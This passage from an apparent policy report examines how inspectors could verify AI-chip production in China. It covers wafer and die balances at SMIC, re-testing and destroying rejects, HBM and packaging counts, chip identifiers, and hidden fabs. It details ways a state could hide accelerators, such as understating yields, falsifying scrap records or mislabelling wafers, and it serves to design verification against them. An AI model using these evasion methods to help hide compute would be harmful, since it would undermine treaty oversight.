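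A freeze removes most of that benefit. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year, the hidden stock would take almost 19 years to fall from 300,000 to 42,000 H100e and 39 years to fall to 5,000. At 25 percent, it would take about 7 and 14 years. The owner might lose fewer than 10 percent a year by keeping spare chips switched off. While computing power is scarce, people also don't discard accelerators just because they are old. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire none in 2026 because demand for older chips remains strong.

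Better algorithms could also require the limit to fall faster than the hidden chips fail. In the earlier example, the limit halved every year, from 5,000 H100e to 156 after five years. Over the same period, 10 percent annual failures would break about two-fifths of the 300,000 hidden H100e, leaving 177,000. The hidden stock would start at 60 times the limit and end at more than 1,100 times.

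## Counting production inside a fab

Inspectors inside SMIC's plants could use the fabs' tracking records to count the logic dies made there, instead of estimating output from machine sales and company accounts. A batch of wafers spends roughly three months in an advanced fab, and the fab tracks it closely because one mistake can ruin it. But the fab's own staff keep the records, so inspectors would need to check each one against something the staff don't control.

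### From blank wafer to good die

The count begins with deliveries of blank wafers. Suppliers' invoices set an upper limit on how many wafers the fab could have processed, and a foreign supplier has little reason to falsify them. However, Chinese companies also make blanks, and the government could tell them to leave a shipment off their invoices. Some blanks also never become chips, because fabs use them to test machines and fill empty slots in furnaces. Suppose a fab buys 300,000 blanks a year, starts products on 240,000 and says it used the rest for testing. If it secretly printed Ascend 910C dies on 5 percent of those test wafers, it would have 3,000 unrecorded wafers. With 80 dies on each and the earlier assumption of an 18 percent yield, that is enough for about 17,000 H100e.

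When a wafer starts production, a machine reads the serial number engraved on it, and the fab's software assigns the wafer to a batch, usually of 25, that has a product code. The log of wafer starts shows how many wafers entered production and what the fab says it is making on them. Anyone who controls the software could enter a false code or leave out a batch. Inspectors can test the log by stopping a carrier of wafers at random and looking up their serial numbers.

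Masks are harder to lie about. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and a lithography machine shines light through it to print that pattern on the wafer. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and they are useless for other designs. The machine can print about 850 square millimetres at a time, so each 910C die, at 665 square millimetres, needs its own exposure. The number of exposures through one mask therefore equals the number of dies printed, apart from partial dies at the wafer's edge. If inspectors kept the accelerator masks in a sealed store and logged every use, the fab could print unrecorded dies only with a duplicate set. A state-controlled mask shop could make one, so inspectors would have to watch the mask makers too.

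The machines' process logs show that the wafers on the start list went through production. An administrator could delete a batch's record, but the machines would then have busy hours that match no recorded batch.

Scrap records account for wafers that enter the fab and never leave as products. They are the easiest records to falsify, because an employee only has to write that a wafer broke. Inspectors should therefore ask to see the pieces. If a fab reported that 2 percent of its 240,000 wafers broke when only 1 percent did, it could keep 2,400 wafers, enough for about 14,000 H100e.

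After the last production step, an electrical tester touches fine needles to each die's contacts and runs a program to check whether the circuits work. The results go onto a wafer map that marks the bad dies, according to *Semiconductor device fabrication*. The map proves only that a die failed the limits in the program. Whoever wrote the program, whether the fab, the chip's designer or a testing company, could have set limits that many usable dies fail.

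The last record covers shipments. A fab usually sends whole wafers and their maps to a packaging company, which saws up the wafers, picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects on a sheet of sticky film. The packaging company's receipts confirm how many wafers arrived, but in China both companies may answer to the same government.

### What the proposals ask for

Only three of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include fab inspections. In the earliest, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggested that inspectors find out how many chips a fab makes and of what kind. Inspectors could estimate an upper limit on output from the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines, and could also examine some chips partway through production. For SMIC, the upper limit would be too high to help much, because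 the same machines print phone processors and older kinds of chips.

Scher and Thiergart propose continuous monitoring by resident inspectors and cameras, plus staff interviews and inventory audits. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. That seems right for placing inspectors and cameras in a fab, but learning to verify its yield would probably take longer. They are less confident about tracking raw materials, because it is unclear whether any are specific enough to AI chips. The third proposal comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

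In 2023, Baker gave a hypothetical example of a nuclear-style regime for advanced fabs. The fab would report its stocks of AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would check that the plant matched its declared design, monitor everything that entered or left, and install instruments on the production line. Baker advised caution about examining the chipmaking machines, because doing so might disrupt production and expose more secrets than examining the chips would.

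Article VI of the MIRI draft would legally require monitoring of AI chips from the fabrication of logic dies and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body approved its monitoring arrangements. The governing council could also cap annual output to prevent any country from building up enough capacity to race ahead after withdrawing. The article leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definition of an AI chip to a future annex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain complicates monitoring, but still consider it "quite feasible" to monitor existing production.

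Scher and colleagues concede that even a complete ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring of fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a fab has shut down. But SMIC would want to go on making phone chips, and inspectors would still have to check that no accelerators were among them. Unlike when counting production, they would not need to know the yield, because a single accelerator wafer would violate the ban.

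The most recent work on fabs, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), mainly surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. A fab could pass such checks on every chip it presented and still make twice as many as it declared. Some of the paper's conclusions also apply to counting. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and it recommends neutral verifiers and ways of sharing data without revealing secrets. It also recommends concentrating the strictest checks on the most critical chips, but this could backfire for counting, because a fab that wanted to hide accelerators would label them as something less critical.

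### Material unaccounted for, in wafers

In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, material unaccounted for is rarely zero, so inspectors have to judge whether a gap is a theft or an ordinary measurement error. They compare it with σ, the standard deviation of the gap that measurement errors alone would produce. With the IAEA's usual 5 percent limit on false alarms and a 90 percent chance of detection,

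smallest detectable loss ≈ 2.9 × σ

Suppose a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and σ is 1 percent of that, or 80 kilograms. Inspectors could then reliably detect only losses above about 230 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities. Annual accounts alone are too imprecise for such a plant, so inspectors also use cameras and seals and draw up balances more often.

A fab looks easier at first, because wafers are separate objects:

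missing wafers = (wafers in the fab at the start + blanks received) − (wafers shipped + wafers scrapped or used for testing + wafers in the fab at the end)

The result should be exactly zero. Counting the wafers in the fab is awkward because an advanced fab runs day and night, while a nuclear plant can stop once a year for inspectors to take inventory. If a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to make, about 60,000 wafers would be moving between machines at any time. Inspectors would have to take a snapshot of the inventory from the fab's software and check a random sample of carriers against it.

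Inspectors can make a second balance for the dies:

missing dies = dies printed on finished wafers − (good dies shipped + good dies in store + rejects shown to inspectors)

This should also be zero if inspectors see the rejects. Otherwise, they can only estimate the number of working chips by multiplying the number of dies by an estimated yield, which makes the fab as hard to check as a plant that handles powder.

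### Five points of yield

A fab that processes 240,000 wafers a year, with 80 dies on each, prints 19.2 million 910C dies a year. If it declares a yield five percentage points below the true one, about 960,000 working dies go unreported. Each accelerator uses two dies, so these could make 480,000 accelerators, or 384,000 H100e, before packaging losses. That is nine times the hidden stock that Plan A would tolerate in China.

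The table shows the smallest misstatement that would reach each threshold discussed earlier. The last column, which the next part explains, assumes a true yield of 18 percent.

| Hidden H100e | Working dies needed | Understatement of yield, in percentage points | Rejects to re-test for a 90% chance of finding a working one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 800 | 0.004 | 45,000 |
| 5,000 | 12,500 | 0.07 | 2,900 |
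| 42,000 | 105,000 | 0.55 | 350 |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 1.3 | 150 |
| 384,000 | 960,000 | 5 | 39 |

Inspectors could not estimate the yield precisely enough to detect most of these. If they could estimate a year's average yield with a standard error of one percentage point, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 225,000 H100e by the nuclear formula.

Inspectors can estimate the yield by comparing product lines. A phone processor and an accelerator die made on the same machines in the same weeks should have about the same density of defects. In the earlier example, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres had a yield of 70 percent, which implied 18 percent for the 910C's die. If SMIC declared 13 percent instead, that would imply a phone processor yield of 66 percent, but inspectors would find 70. SMIC could understate the phone yield as well, but phones are on public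 sale, so outsiders have some idea of how many processors it made.

But the standard model with clustered defects predicts 24 percent for the 910C's die from the same phone data. The choice of model changes the prediction by six points, which is more than the lie. The comparison could still expose a much bigger lie, such as declaring a yield of 10 percent when the true figure is 40. Inspectors should also be suspicious if one product's yield drops just as an agreement takes effect while the others stay the same.

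### Checking and destroying the rejects

Inspectors don't need to estimate the yield if they control the rejects. If the fab records a working die as failed, either the die is still among the rejects, where a second test can find it, or someone has taken it and the count of rejects will be one short. Inspectors therefore need to re-test a random sample of the rejects and count the rest.

The sampling formula used for teardowns also applies here. With an 18 percent yield, a fab that hid 105,000 working dies among its rejects would record about 15.8 million rejects, of which 0.66 percent would work. A random sample of 350 rejects would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one working die. Even the strictest threshold requires only 45,000 re-tests, less than a day's work for a fab that tests about 53,000 dies a day.

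A reject that works when re-tested is not always a sign of cheating, since a needle may have made poor contact in the first test. If such honest mistakes affected 0.5 percent of rejects, about 79,000 working dies a year would fail by accident, enough for 31,000 H100e. A re-test could still expose a five-point lie, because too many of the rejects would work, but it could not detect 800 stolen dies among 79,000 mistakes.

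The re-test also has to differ from the first test, because a rigged program will give the same wrong answer twice. Inspectors could bring their own tester, or use a simple program that checks only whether the die can do arithmetic at a useful speed. The simple program would also help with partly defective dies. *Semiconductor device fabrication* notes that very few processors have every core working, and that companies sell many of the others as cheaper products. A die with three dead cores might be rejected for sale but still be good enough for a secret project.

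The safest rule is probably to count every die as working until an inspector has seen it destroyed. Article V of the MIRI draft already treats broken and surplus AI chips this way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in security devices, proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. If a treaty extended the rule to bare dies, a fab would gain nothing by understating its yield. Destruction would also be easy to organise because the rejects weigh so little. A blank wafer weighs about 130 grams, so all 240,000 wafers weigh around 31 tonnes, and the rejects from a typical day would weigh less than a person. The fab could keep some rejects under seal to study their defects.

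The country could still try to take a working die and put an old reject in its place. This is nearly impossible while the wafer is in one piece, so inspectors should choose their samples before sawing. Afterwards they can compare the wafer map with the film at the packaging company, where each removed die has left an empty space.

With the rejects under control, the fab would have to hide whole wafers. Making 42,000 H100e at an 18 percent yield would take about 7,300 wafers a year, or 20 a day. Each starts as a blank wafer, goes through hundreds of machines and is exposed through the accelerator masks, so inspectors would have many more chances to notice a hidden wafer than a false entry on a wafer map.

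### Fabs that also make phone and military chips

The easiest way to hide an accelerator wafer may be to declare it as another product. If SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month and declares 20,000 of them for Ascend dies, it has 40,000 a month for other products. Printing accelerators on one in forty of those would use 12,000 wafers a year, enough for about 69,000 H100e.

Scher and colleagues write that AI chips and smartphone chips are "easily differentiated", because AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and special units for multiplying matrices. The memory is not much help to inspectors inside a fab, because the packaging plant adds it later. They could start with the grid of dies on the wafer. A wafer holds about 80 dies for the 910C, 143 for the Ascend 950 and 450 for a 140-square-millimetre phone processor. Inspectors could tell these apart with a camera at the exit,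 without recording any circuits.

Die size alone can't identify an accelerator, though. Some server processors and network chips are also large, and Huawei could design an accelerator out of several dies as small as a phone processor. Inspectors would therefore need to look at the layout, because an accelerator repeats the same arithmetic unit over much of its area. The upper layers of wiring cover these units on a finished wafer, so the best time to photograph them is partway through production. The units are many micrometres across, while the finest wires in SMIC's newest process are about 33 nanometres apart, so a deliberately blurred picture could show what kind of chip it is without revealing how SMIC made it.

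Inspectors could also ask for the design files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that fabs such as SMIC see much of their customers' designs, and that experts can infer a chip's performance from either the design or a finished sample. SMIC would therefore struggle to claim ignorance of which of its products are accelerators. But a complete design file would be valuable to a competitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security, check the security features built into chips. The same group could probably confirm what each declared design is for.

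Military chips are harder to check, because China would surely refuse to show foreign inspectors the design of a missile's processor. If military chips were exempt and took up 2 percent of SMIC's advanced wafers, 14,400 wafers a year would go unchecked, enough to hide about 83,000 H100e. Many military chips don't need the newest process, so China could move their production to a plant whose machines are too old to make useful accelerators. For the rest, a sealed device could photograph each wafer, check it for repeated arithmetic units and display only "yes" or "no". Researchers have built devices on this principle that measure a nuclear warhead's radiation and hide the reading. Both sides would have to trust a wafer device, and nobody appears to have built one.

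### Espionage, cost and sovereignty

Chip companies guard their production data closely. Hasler (2022) notes that the data need protection from industrial espionage and may include customer information that a company cannot legally share. Inspectors who spent months in a fab would learn who its customers are, how much each one orders, and what its yields are. They might also learn some of the settings that make the process work.

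SMIC has to worry about Washington as well as commercial rivals. US officials could use its yields to judge how well the export controls are working, and a list of its machines and suppliers to decide which sales to block next. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves a country is complying may also make it less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

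One reply is to give inspectors only enough access to check for violations, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Under the scheme described here, inspectors could count wafers, masks and rejects without learning furnace temperatures or etching gas recipes. Cryptography could reduce their access further. Hasler's project aims to let companies in the chip supply chain compute jointly on their data while keeping each company's input private. In principle, a wafer supplier, a fab and a packaging company could use such a method to show that their numbers agree without revealing them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing* describes a commercial reason to develop this too, since chipmakers increasingly need to share data to raise their yields but fear leaks.

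However, private computation does not ensure that the inputs are true, so three companies that agreed on the same lie would pass. Inspectors would still need to handle actual wafers, and they would unavoidably learn some secrets. Whether China would accept that depends largely on what it gets in return. A promise not to use inspection data for export controls would help, but China might reasonably doubt it.

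Cost seems a weaker objection. A hundred resident inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, about 0.2 percent of SMIC's annual revenue as projected from its latest quarter. Delays could cost more, especially if inspectors stopped machines or brought dust into the cleanroom. That risk is a good reason to rely on cameras, random checks of carriers and re-tests, and not to interfere with the machines.

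Koopmanschap and Barten judge a production-monitoring regime to be technically sufficient, but they explicitly leave sovereignty out of that judgment. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already station inspectors in private plants. The United States puts two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government. A closer precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, including in China. They tour the site, agree on an inspection plan, examine the equipment and review the records. This precedent shows that such visits are possible, but not that China would agree to them at an advanced fab, which matters more to its economy and armed forces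 than most chemical plants do.

### What anyone has tried

No government appears to have let foreign inspectors account for the output of a chip fab. Most of what such inspections would need already exists separately. Fabs record serial numbers, process logs and wafer maps every day, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

Gate monitoring also has a precedent, but it is less useful because chips are much smaller than missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A 910C die weighs just over a gram before thinning. The 105,000 dies for 42,000 H100e would weigh about 125 kilograms and fit in the back of a car, and the 800 dies for 320 H100e would fit in a lunchbox.

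Chip designers already face a similar problem, because a dishonest fab can fill a customer's order and then run a "third shift" to make extra copies for itself. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) is part of a body of research on preventing this. Logic locking adds circuits that keep a chip from working properly until someone enters a secret key, so the fab can't use or sell the extra copies. This protects a designer from a fab, but under a treaty the designer (Huawei) and the fab (SMIC) might be cheating together. An inspectorate would therefore have to hold the keys and make sure that no unlocked version of the design existed.

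Other efforts concern the authenticity of each chip. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a digital record that follows a device from raw wafer to finished product, with cryptographic signatures and independent audits. The US National Security Agency published two reports in August 2026 on threats to custom chips during design and manufacture, according to the chip company Rambus. Signatures would make entries hard to alter later, but a fab could still sign a false entry. A signature from an inspector's camera or tester would be more reliable.

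A fab in any country could run a trial without a treaty by hiding a known number of working dies during an ordinary month and inviting inspectors to find them. Wasil and colleagues recommend adversarial exercises to test verification methods, though they mainly have discussions in mind, rather than tests on a real production line. Repeating the trial for a few months would show how often honest fabs reject working dies by mistake and how many hidden dies inspectors miss.

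## Counting at packaging and memory plants

A logic die that leaves SMIC's fab unrecorded can't compute anything until someone joins it to a second die and, in most designs, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other companies do that work in other buildings, so inspectors can count the dies again there and compare the result with the fab's figures. To hide accelerators, a country would then need consistent false records at the fab, the packaging plant and the memory plant.

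A second count may still come too late to stop a country that is willing to wait. Logic dies keep for years, so the country could store an unreported batch in a die bank until it had memory to spare.

### What goes in and what comes out

SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a large Chinese packaging company, describes most of the steps an inspector would watch. Customers send the company finished wafers and pay a fee for the work. Each customer should therefore have its own record of what it sent and got back, which inspectors can compare with the plant's.

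The packaging plant first adds tiny metal bumps to each wafer as electrical contacts, tests the dies with needles and saws them apart. Inspectors would match the wafers' serial numbers to the fab's shipping records and count the dies that passed the test. They would also log the type and serial number of each arriving memory stack. The plant then places dies and stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. It mounts the interposer on a larger base, which plugs into a circuit board, and tests the result.

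A Huawei Ascend 910C has two logic dies, eight memory stacks and presumably one interposer, so the plant's figures should satisfy

packages begun = logic dies used ÷ 2 = HBM stacks used ÷ 8 = interposers used

packages begun = finished accelerators + failed packages

The plant should keep parts that break before assembly so that inspectors can examine them. Any mismatch that broken parts don't account for needs an explanation. If the plant used 1,000 more dies than its interposers and memory could account for, someone may have taken the extra dies elsewhere.

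The easiest lie is again to overstate failures. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's packages work. If the plant began 537,500 packages in a year and 90 percent worked, but it declared only 80 percent, it could secretly remove about 54,000 working accelerators, or 43,000 H100e. Inspectors should count the failures, test a sample and watch the plant crush the rest. If the plant tried to hide 320 H100e by declaring 400 working accelerators as failures, they would be among roughly 107,500 declared failures. Inspectors would need to test about 620 of these to have a 90 percent chance of finding a working one, compared with 45,000 tests for the same threshold at the fab.

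Crushing failed packages matters because they contain valuable parts. Some Chinese companies already recover foreign HBM from partly assembled modules, according to Wang and colleagues. If a plant could recover every stack from 107,500 failed 910Cs, it would have enough memory for another 86,000. It would surely recover fewer, but a package with one failed stack might also be useful as it is.

### Memory for 960,000 hidden dies

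In the fab example, SMIC understated its yield by five percentage points and kept 960,000 working 910C dies, enough to start 480,000 packages. At an 80 percent packaging yield, 384,000 of those packages would work, providing about 307,000 H100e.

The table compares what those packages would need with what Huawei would need for the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

| | 430,000 declared 910Cs | Hidden batch | Total |
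|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1,075,000 | 960,000 | 2,035,000 |
| HBM stacks | 4.3 million | 3.84 million | 8.14 million |
| Interposers | 537,500 | 480,000 | 1,017,500 |
| Failed packages | 107,500 | 96,000 | 203,500 |
| Finished accelerators | 430,000 | 384,000 | 814,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate implies that Huawei has about 4.3 million memory stacks available for 910Cs this year. If inspectors confirmed that figure and saw all the stacks go into declared packages, none would be left for the hidden batch. Huawei could divert stacks from declared production, but it would then have enough for only 46,000 declared 910Cs. It would have to explain why output had fallen by almost nine-tenths, or where 3.84 million stacks had gone.

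Smaller diversions are harder to detect. Hiding 42,000 H100e, the amount Plan A would tolerate, takes 525,000 stacks, or 12 percent of the supply. Hiding 5,000 H100e takes 1.5 percent, and hiding 320 takes 0.1 percent. Estimates of China's memory supply from outside the country are much too rough to detect diversions of these sizes, but inspectors who log each stack could be accurate enough.

Inspectors also shouldn't assume that a hidden accelerator has the usual eight memory stacks. A designer could connect only four, which would halve the memory needed and slow down some kinds of work. To calculate an upper limit on production, inspectors should use the smallest number of stacks that would still make the chip useful.

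### Accelerators with ordinary memory

The memory limit doesn't apply to an accelerator that needs no HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones. It has the same logic dies as the HBM version, the 950DT, but moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Epoch AI explains that the lower speed slows the chip little when a model processes a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. It slows the chip more when the model generates its answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

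If the 960,000 hidden dies were for the Ascend 950, a packaging plant could turn them into 384,000 accelerators with ordinary memory instead of HBM. These would provide 192,000 H100e, more than four times Plan A's allowance, and a count of HBM would not detect them. They would need about 61 million gigabytes of memory, the amount in five million phones with 12 gigabytes each. China buys well over 200 million phones a year, so a count of ordinary memory would hardly reveal the extra use.

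Inspectors could still detect the missing logic dies if they had a reliable count from the fab. At the packaging plant, they should record every package that contains an accelerator's logic dies, whatever memory is beside them, and X-ray a sample to check what is inside. Epoch AI thinks CXMT may have designed a special memory for the 950PR. If so, inspectors could count those parts at CXMT much as they would count HBM, because phones wouldn't use them.

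Epoch AI sees no sign of further accelerators like this in Huawei's plans through 2029. But those plans are for products that have to sell. A country running a secret project might accept slower memory if that made the chips harder to detect.

Counting interposers has a similar weakness. SJ Semiconductor is testing a version made of organic material, and has developed another that uses small silicon bridges instead of one large piece of silicon. A plant could package hidden dies on either, and its count of silicon interposers would still balance. Inspectors would need to count every type of part that joins dies, and add new types as the technology changes.

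### Old stacks and new ones

Even for chips that do need HBM, inspectors have to know how much of it the country started with. By Epoch AI's figures, about 6.1 million of the 10.4 million foreign stacks in Huawei's stockpile should now be inside working accelerators, and 2.8 million were still in storage at the beginning of 2026. If the assumed packaging yield is right, the remaining 1.5 million went into packages that failed. If those stacks are instead in a warehouse, they could supply about 150,000 more 910Cs, or 120,000 H100e.

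Inspectors could check the account of foreign memory stacks by comparing the number that Samsung and the other sellers sold with the number found, counting eight for each 910C. They should seal the remaining stacks on the first day and ask for any failed packages the plants have kept. Later, an accelerator with old foreign memory but a recent packaging date would suggest an undeclared store of stacks. The old stacks don't fit the 950DT, so a country hiding them would also need to hide dies from the 910C or another compatible chip.

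New Chinese memory is a growing problem. The table converts Wang and colleagues' forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity into stacks, using the earlier assumption of about 16 working stacks per wafer. The last column shows the share of a year's output that the hidden 910C batch would require.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Stacks a year at that rate | Share needed for the hidden batch |
|---|---|---|---|
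| 2025 | 5,000 | 1.0 million | 390% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 5.8 million | 66% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 10.7 million | 36% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 19.5 million | 20% |

CXMT would have needed almost four years to make enough memory for the batch at its 2025 rate, but would need about ten weeks at its 2028 rate, and less with better yields. A country that stored 960,000 dies in 2026 might therefore find it fairly easy to package them in 2028.

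Counting inside the memory plants too would remedy this. HBM dies have vertical copper connections through the silicon, which ordinary memory dies lack, so inspectors could recognise them before stacking. They would then check that the number of dies matches the number in finished stacks and destroyed failures. At the 2028 rate, understating the assumed 70 percent stacking yield by one point would hide about 280,000 stacks, enough for roughly 28,000 910Cs.

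CXMT's public accounts won't help much with counting HBM. The prospectus for its share listing doesn't mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. The step that stacks memory dies into HBM may also happen outside CXMT's own buildings. Two packaging and testing companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, have plants next to CXMT's fab in Hefei, and Xinfeng gets more than 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT. CXMT also works with Tongfu, a much larger packaging company. An inspector who visited only CXMT's own sites could therefore miss the stacking.

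### China's packaging companies

Advanced packaging in China is concentrated enough for inspectors to start with a handful of companies. According to a stockbroker's report, *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (Li, 2026), SJ Semiconductor earned 85 percent of mainland China's 2024 revenue from packaging that joins dies on an interposer. Its main domestic rivals are JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Li notes that some traditional packaging companies do only the last step, mounting the joined dies on a larger base. One accelerator may therefore pass through two companies, and inspectors would have to seal and count the shipments between them.

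The customers are concentrated as well. SJ Semiconductor's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), published when the company listed in Shanghai in April, reports that one unnamed customer provided 74 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025, up from 41 percent in 2022. Huawei is an obvious candidate, though SJ Semiconductor also packages phone processors and other chips.

This concentration makes the plants easier to find but their records less independent. SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014, and its chairman is a former SMIC executive. It now has no controlling shareholder, but a plant that depends on one customer for three-quarters of its revenue would find it hard to refuse that customer a favour, and the government could pressure both.

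Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerator production to nearly double in 2026, but SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging grew by only 2.6 percent in the first half of the year. Other companies may have done the extra packaging, or most of the increase may come later in the year. Packaging prices may have fallen, or the 950PR may need a cheaper kind of packaging. Epoch AI's estimate may also be too high. An inspector with access to the plant's order book could quickly find out which explanation is right.

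The 85 percent share is unlikely to last. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are all expanding into this work. SJ Semiconductor began building two plants in Jiangyin and Shanghai in May and June 2026, at a planned cost of almost 20 billion yuan.

A secret packaging line would cost far less than an advanced fab. One of SJ Semiconductor's earlier projects is to add capacity for 16,000 wafers a month in three years for 8.4 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. If each interposer covers 2,550 square millimetres, roughly the largest the company makes in silicon, about 14 would fit on a wafer, and packaging the hidden batch in a year would take about 2,900 wafers a month. If cost is proportional to capacity, a line of that size would cost around $200 million.

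Export controls wouldn't do much to prevent it. Epoch AI found that most of the tools for hybrid bonding, an advanced way of stacking dies, fall outside US controls. Wang and colleagues believe the controls constrain CXMT and its partners less in packaging than in making the memory dies. Foreign toolmakers could still tell inspectors which machines they sold and to whom. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025. Information from foreign toolmakers will become a weaker check as Chinese companies such as Naura bring out their own machines.

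A hidden packaging line would also need materials, and SJ Semiconductor reports that the core materials for multi-chip packaging are scarce. A new buyer might therefore attract attention while the shortage lasts. Counting logic dies and memory stacks as they leave the plants that make them is a more lasting safeguard, because a secret packaging line would need both even if inspectors at SJ Semiconductor never detected it.

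### Giving each accelerator an identity

An accelerator is not complete until it has been packaged, so the final test is a good time to give each one an identity and enter it in the inspectors' ledger. The entry should list the wafers its logic dies came from and the serial numbers of its memory stacks, so that inspectors can trace a discrepancy back to the fab or the memory plant.

A printed serial number is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest two stronger kinds of identifier and expect them to take one to three years to develop. One is a secret key stored in the chip, which the chip would use to sign a random number from the inspector. The other is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny, accidental differences in manufacture. Inspectors would send the new chip a set of electrical challenges and store its replies. At a later audit they would repeat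 one of those challenges, and a substitute chip should give a different reply. They should use each challenge in only one audit, since an operator could record the reply and reuse it.

Neither is foolproof. Whoever installs the secret keys could keep copies. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Inspectors would have even less reason to trust security circuits that Huawei designed and SMIC made. They could examine a random sample of the chips in a laboratory, but using cameras and seals as well would be safer.

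Once an accelerator has an identity, inspectors can track it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* proposes a central database that records each chip's owner, declared use and transfers from manufacture onward. Baker would allow data-centre chips only in declared factories, data centres, stores and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be clear evidence of a violation.

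Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip, because the chain of custody that Baker and colleagues propose relies on random checks that continue until the chips are destroyed. Suppose a register lists 1.5 million accelerators as powerful as the 910C. If chips totaling 42,000 H100e were missing, 65 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Inspectors would need about 550 checks for the same chance if 5,000 H100e were missing, and about 8,600 if 320 H100e were missing.

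Baker and colleagues would consider exempting people who own only a few chips. That would save a lot of work, but a government could abuse it by dividing a hidden cluster among fictitious owners. If the exemption covered ten accelerators per owner, 625 such owners could hold 5,000 H100e. Inspectors would need to sample some small owners, or at least confirm that they are real.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding a chip's last registered owner responsible if the chip disappears. This would give companies a reason to check their buyers and could work well against ordinary smuggling, but it would do little to deter a company that let its chips disappear on the government's orders. Under a treaty, the country would also have to answer for the missing chips.

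As with teardowns, random checks can't select an accelerator that was never on the register. Inspectors might still find one while visiting a data centre or a repair shop. They wouldn't need to work out which owner had lost it, because an unregistered accelerator would itself violate these rules.

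## Ruling out a hidden fab

The counts described so far all start from plants the country has declared. Inspectors could account for every wafer at SMIC and every memory stack at CXMT while the country made accelerators at an undeclared plant. To rule that out, they need evidence from outside the declared plants. The best source is probably lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, because very few companies make the kind an advanced fab needs.

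### What a secret fab would need

A hidden fab could be small. With the yields assumed earlier, one wafer of Ascend 910C dies provides about 4.6 H100e after packaging. Making 42,000 H100e a year, the amount Plan A would tolerate, would take about 760 wafers a month, or just over 1 percent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

A plant of that size would not use much power or water. If each wafer takes 2,000 kilowatt-hours and 10 tonnes of water, which are plausible round numbers for an advanced process, the plant would draw about 2 megawatts and use 250 tonnes of water a day. Its actual power use could be several times higher, because the air filters run day and night however few wafers the plant makes. But even 10 megawatts is not much more than the 6 megawatts used by a data centre with 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart thought would hardly stand out.

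The clean room is harder to disguise as an ordinary warehouse because it needs heavy air handling, gas tanks and waste treatment. A plant that makes older chips already has all of these, so an advanced line would be easier to hide inside such a plant than at a new, remote site.

Tracking purchases of materials gives inspectors some help. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating for wafers) that deep-ultraviolet machines use, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Foreign suppliers therefore know roughly how much China buys. But declared fabs use the same coatings, and coating another 760 wafers a month would barely increase those fabs' orders.

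The cost of a hidden fab would not deter a government. An immersion lithography machine, the type SMIC uses for its advanced chips, costs nearly $90 million, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly a quarter of spending on chipmaking equipment. On that basis, a fab with two immersion machines would need about $720 million of equipment, and probably more, because even a small line needs at least one of every kind of machine. China's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion.

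Experienced staff are scarcer. In a 2021 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in making chip equipment. Running a fab takes similar experience. A secret one would need perhaps several hundred people, many of them from SMIC or its rivals, and their former colleagues might wonder where they had gone.

### How many machines a fab needs

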